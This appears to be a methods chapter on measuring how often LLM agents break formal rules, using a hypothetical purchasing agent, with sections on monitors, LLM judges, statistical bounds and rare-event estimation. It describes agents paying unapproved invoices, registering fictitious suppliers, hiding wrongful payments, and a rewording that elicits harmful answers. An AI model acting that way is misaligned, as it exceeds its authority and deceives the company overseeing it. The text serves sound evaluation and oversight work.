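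Violations also need careful counting, because one action can break several rules. In the truck puzzle that Alamdari and colleagues used, one rule allows packages only in the first area of the truck, another only in the first two, and a third only in the first three. Putting a package in the fourth area breaks all three, so it adds three violations to the count.

Alamdari and colleagues' resetting monitor can also count a legitimate action as a violation, because it restarts a rule after every satisfaction as well as after every violation. Suppose "approved" is true only at the step when the manager approves an invoice. That step satisfies the approval rule, the monitor restarts it, and the agent's later, legitimate payment counts as a violation. To prevent this, "approved" has to stay true from the approval onward. They also report violation rates for agents with and without interventions,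 but do not define the denominator, so a reader cannot compare those rates with another experiment's.

### Empty satisfaction

The rule about flagged suppliers holds in every run where the company flags no suppliers. This is called vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example: "every request is eventually acknowledged" holds in any system that never produces a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuous satisfaction, but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that usually check the work of AI agents.

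A purchasing experiment with formal specifications can use the older technique. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a version for a single recorded trace, in which a program replaces one occurrence of a proposition with "false" and checks the trace again. If the trace still satisfies the formula, that occurrence did not affect the result. For example, replacing "paid" in □(invoice → ◇paid) gives □¬invoice, which is true only if no invoice ever arrived.

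This technique cannot distinguish restraint from idleness. Replacing "approved" with "false" in ¬pay W approved gives □¬pay, which means that the agent never pays. An agent that refused a growing discount for 20 days while waiting for an approval that never came satisfies this formula, but so does an agent that never opened its e-mail. An agent that does no business at all satisfies all four obligations.

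A report of the violation rate therefore needs two companions, the number of opportunities and a measure of task success:

| Agent | Violations | Opportunities | Orders filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Timid | 0 | 400 | 60% |
| Busy | 4 | 2,000 | 95% |

The idle agent has no violation rate, since zero divided by zero is undefined. The timid agent has a perfect record but leaves much of its work undone. If opportunities were independent, its record would also be weaker evidence of a low rate than the busy agent's, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be 0.75% for the timid agent and 0.46% for the busy agent.

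### Language models as judges

Once the reference labels exist, a formal monitor can read them and return the verdicts. An experimenter could instead give the whole log to a language model, which would save writing formulas. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment with TRAC, their monitoring system.

Several language-model agents first produced logs in the truck puzzle, the cooking game and the science game, under 27, four and five rules respectively. Other models then audited the logs in one of four ways:

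- A judge read the log and the rules in English, and reported the violations.
- A judge also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A judge received the examples and a list of the propositions that were really true at each step.
- A model only labeled the propositions, and the formal monitor worked out the violations.

Alamdari and colleagues scored each method over 40 runs. They got the reference verdicts by running the same monitor on labels that a program computed from the game state. Language-model labels combined with a monitor scored highest throughout, and even small labeling models matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. The labels did not have to be perfect, since no model labeled the truck puzzle with more than 79% accuracy.

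Giving the judges the true propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble with the order and timing of events as well as with recognizing them.

The scoring somewhat favors the monitor, because a judge loses points if it reads an English rule differently from the person who translated it into LTL. The F1 score also counts correctly identified satisfactions, so an auditor that called everything a satisfaction would score 0.95 on a log with 95 satisfactions and five violations. An experimenter who cares about violations should report precision and recall for violations alone.

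To study timing separately, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial logs in which each step mentions a random animal, shape, color and number. Labeling such a log is trivial, and a model cannot use knowledge of how offices work to guess what comes next. The models had to decide whether a log satisfied a simple formula (event A, then event B at some later step) or a complex one with 16 branching paths. Half of the logs satisfied the formula, so guessing would be right half the time. Each setting used 40 samples across ten random seeds.

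| What varied | Range | Simple formula | Complex formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Smaller models fell to chance; frontier models declined too |
| Number of constraints | 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | Frontier models declined too |

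The longest gap happens to match the purchasing test. If 60 days take 2,000 steps, the 30-day payment period takes 1,000.

These results do not fully isolate each cause. The logs grew longer along with the gaps, so length may explain some of the decline. In the complex tests, the typical gap also changed with the number of constraints, from about 23 steps with one to 117 with five and 40 with 20. Newer models may do better, but a monitor with correct labels makes no timing errors of this kind at any log length.

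### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the purchasing agent finishes 40 runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 7.2%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 7.2%. The agent could still be breaking a rule in about one run out of 14.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the rate per run |
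|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For small rates, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Comparing two arms can take as many runs. If agents with plain-language rules break them in 2% of runs and agents with a formal specification in 1%, an experiment needs about 2,300 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference between 30% and 1% could be detected in a few dozen runs.

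Opportunities in the same run are not independent, so counting them instead of runs can make the bound too low. An agent that loses the approval rule in a compaction may mishandle every later invoice, and one that still has the rule may handle them all correctly. Forty clean runs with 50 opportunities each therefore don't justify the 0.15% bound that 2,000 clean independent trials would give.

Statisticians call this clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of language-model evaluations, cites the economics literature on it. With m opportunities per run and a correlation of ρ between them, the usual approximation divides the total number of opportunities by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 2,000 opportunities count as about 339. The bound is then about 0.9%, six times the bound without this correction. If ρ =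 0.5, the opportunities count as only 78, and the bound rises to 3.7%.

The experimenter cannot estimate the correlation from runs without violations, so has to use pilot runs or the no-rules arm, and should show the bound for several values of the correlation. Outcomes can also depend on something the runs share. If all 40 runs use the same manager, suppliers and wording of the discount offer, they show how the agent's behavior varies by chance in one company. They provide much less evidence about other companies, so some runs should use different companies.

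#### Violations that take several steps

A low rate of single violations does not rule out a longer scheme. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study evaluations that split a dangerous task into ordered milestones and test the agent a few times from the start of each one. They ask what zero successes across all these tests would imply about an agent that can keep trying.

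The number of attempts a test result covers depends on what the agent loses when it fails. One calculation, based on ten failures at each of four milestones, estimates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is up to 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

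A purchasing agent might register a fictitious supplier, get it cleared, place an order and obtain approval for the invoice. Even if the invoice is not approved, the supplier is still registered and cleared, so the higher violation rate is the relevant one.

Even that figure assumes that the agent's chance of success at each milestone never exceeds the chance measured in the test, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a hidden condition, such as a careless manager, is present with probability r and makes every attempt succeed. The agent then succeeds at two milestones with probability r, not r², because the same condition makes both attempts succeed.

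### False alarms from an imperfect judge

Some violations still need a judge to detect them, for example when the agent hides a wrongful payment behind an ambiguous message. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 cases, there are 100 violations, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900 cases. About 92% of the flags are false, and the judge flags 1.09% of all cases, almost 11 times the true violation rate.

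*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that the raw share of flagged cases is an unbiased estimate only when the judge is perfect. A standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, is

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 ≈ 0.001, which is the true rate. In practice, the experimenter has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases with known answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate.

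When violations are rare, that uncertainty can exceed the violation rate itself. With 1,000 innocent cases in the calibration set, the standard error of the specificity is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the 0.1% rate the experimenter wants to measure. A specificity estimate of 99.1% would double the corrected rate to 0.2%, while an estimate of 98.9% would make it slightly negative.

Checking the flags by hand is more practical. In 2,000 opportunities, this judge would raise about 22 flags, of which two would be real, and someone with access to the reference records could examine them all in a day. That person should also examine a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how often the judge misses violations. If the judge raises no flags in 40 runs and catches 90% of runs with a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 7.2% / 0.9 = 8%. If it catches half, the bound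 is 14%.

### Estimating rare violations

Running an agent thousands of times takes a lot of computing. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a simulation with one language-model agent. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds without the language model, and each run needed 61 calls to it. At the same 7.3 seconds per call, a purchasing run of 2,000 calls would take about four hours, and 2,995 such runs would take more than 16 months on one machine. Many machines could share the work, and several statistical methods could reduce the total.

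#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from a second model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference in probability. Suppose the original model produces a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the second model produces it with probability 0.1. Each time the answer appears, it gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 samples, on average, to produce the answer once.

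Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the second model by altering the original model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. To show why rare outputs matter, they also put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. When they took only the model's likeliest answer, 1.6% of the requests succeeded, but when they took 10,000 samples per request, 74% succeeded at least once.

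The method requires the model's weights, a reliable judge, and a second, altered model that can produce everything the original can. The last requirement is easy to meet in theory, but if the altered model pays invoices early in obvious ways while the original invents suppliers, a few hundred samples from the altered model may include no invented suppliers, which are the more important violation. The estimate would then be too low, and there would be no sign of the error in the data.

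Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering. Their formula for conversations computes the weight as a product over all the turns, which can become unstable in a long purchasing run. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 2,000 steps, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of more than 400 million. A handful of runs would then determine the whole estimate. Importance sampling is therefore better suited to single decisions, such as the agent's next action when it faces an unapproved invoice and a 10% discount.

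Even a good estimate for one decision may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.0002 to 0.45. The purchasing experiment would therefore need estimates for many wordings of each offer.

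#### Copying promising runs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no second model. It samples from the original model but regularly shifts sampling effort toward partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

An experimenter could do something similar with saved simulations. Suppose 100 purchasing runs start with a weight of 1/100 each, and in ten of them the agent drafts a payment for an unapproved invoice. The experimenter makes ten copies of each of these ten runs, gives each copy a weight of 1/1,000, and lets the copies continue. If five of the 100 copies make the payment, the estimated violation rate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

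Copying a run partway through requires a simulator that can save and restore its exact state, including the agent's memory. The method also requires violations to have warning signs. If the agent sometimes pays early without first drafting the payment, copying runs that contain a draft does not help find those violations. Because the copies share a history, five early payments from copies of one run are weaker evidence than five from different runs.

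#### Testing until the answer is clear

Statistical model checking uses sampled runs to estimate whether a system satisfies a formula with high enough probability. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that safety is probabilistic for agents with random behavior, and describes a temporal logic that can state the required probability. For the purchasing agent, the requirement might be that ¬pay W approved holds with probability at least 0.999.

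*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes the usual procedure, the sequential probability ratio test. The experimenter chooses an acceptable rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁, and keeps a running score. A violation adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the score, and a clean run adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. Testing stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit.

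With an acceptable rate of 0.1%, an unacceptable rate of 1%, and a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are ±2.94. Each violation adds 2.30 and each clean run subtracts about 0.009, so the test rejects the agent after two early violations or accepts it after 326 clean runs. If one violation occurs, the test needs about 580 clean runs to accept the agent.

This saves runs by rejecting bad agents quickly. For a well-behaved agent, it saves none over a fixed test, which needs 299 clean runs to establish a bound of 1%. Accepting an agent does not prove that its violation rate is below 0.1%, because the test only has to distinguish that rate from 1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.4% could be accepted or rejected. The calculation assumes independent runs and a constant rate, so it does not suit an agent that is still learning.

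#### Forecasts from the tail

A company may process far more invoices than any test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst cases in a large deployment from the worst cases in a small test. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.

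For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 purchasing situations has a 0.1% chance of a violation, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in the number of situations raises the score by about 0.41. Extending the line gives a chance of about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 situations and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. In their wider set of tests for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. These forecasts are accurate enough to help decide whether a problem deserves attention, but too rough to show that a rate is below 0.1%.

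The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if a supplier adapts to the agent or a change in the company's software opens a new shortcut. Because the line depends on only ten points, an unusual test set can shift it considerably. Situations in which no sample contains a violation have no usable score, so an agent that rarely commits violations may leave too few points to fit the line.

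The experimenter still needs ordinary runs alongside these methods. The experimenter can use the methods to find risky situations and estimate how risky they are, then check some of the estimates by direct sampling where violations are common enough to count.

### Severity

A violation count gives equal weight to a $20 payment made an hour before approval and a $400,000 payment to a fictitious supplier. If one agent makes 20 early payments of $50 each and another makes a single unapproved payment of $400,000, the first has 20 times as many violations, but the second has put 400 times as much money at risk.

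The experimenter should report violations in a few severity classes, along with the amounts involved. For the purchasing agent, the classes could depend on the sum, whether the company can recover it, and whether the agent concealed what it did. People who do not know which arm of the experiment a log comes from should assign the classes. Where an obligation concerns a measured quantity, such as a spending limit, the experimenter can use signal temporal logic to measure how far the agent was from compliance.

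An average loss is useful, but it can hide the risk of a rare disaster. If 40 runs are clean and the largest possible unauthorized payment in a run is $500,000, the data are compatible with an expected loss of up to 7.2% × $500,000, or about $36,000 per run. Lowering the agent's payment limit to $5,000 would reduce that figure to $360 without further testing.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Most of these choices can change the result, so the experimenter should make them before seeing any data. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that choosing the number of tests or the acceptance rule after seeing responses invalidates the original error guarantee.

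An agent that breaks a rule in 7.2% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 40 runs without a violation. If a team tries five slightly different prompts that don't change the violation rate, with 40 runs for each, the chance that at least one batch is clean is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A report that described only the clean batch would look the same as an honest report of a single attempt.

Testing several obligations creates a milder version of the same problem. If each of four bounds has 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80%. To have 95% confidence in all four, the experimenter can calculate each at 98.75%, which raises the bound after 40 clean runs from 7.2% to 10.4%.

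The measured violation rate also depends on which runs are excluded. Suppose the software crashes in five of 45 runs, three of those five contain a violation, and the other 40 runs contain none. Excluding the crashed runs gives a rate of 0%, while keeping them gives 6.7%. Either policy might be defensible, but only if the experimenter chose it beforehand.

A dated plan, lodged with someone outside the project before the first scored run, should settle at least the following:

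- the main rate, its divisor and the definition of an opportunity;
- the number of runs, or the rule for stopping;
- the treatment of crashed runs, undecided obligations and exploits of the simulator;
- the severity classes and the procedure for checking the judge;
- the comparisons between arms, and the result that would count as failure.

If the agent does something the plan did not anticipate, such as buying store credit before approval, the report should describe it and count it separately. The experimenter can then add that behavior to the plan and measure how often it occurs in a fresh set of runs.
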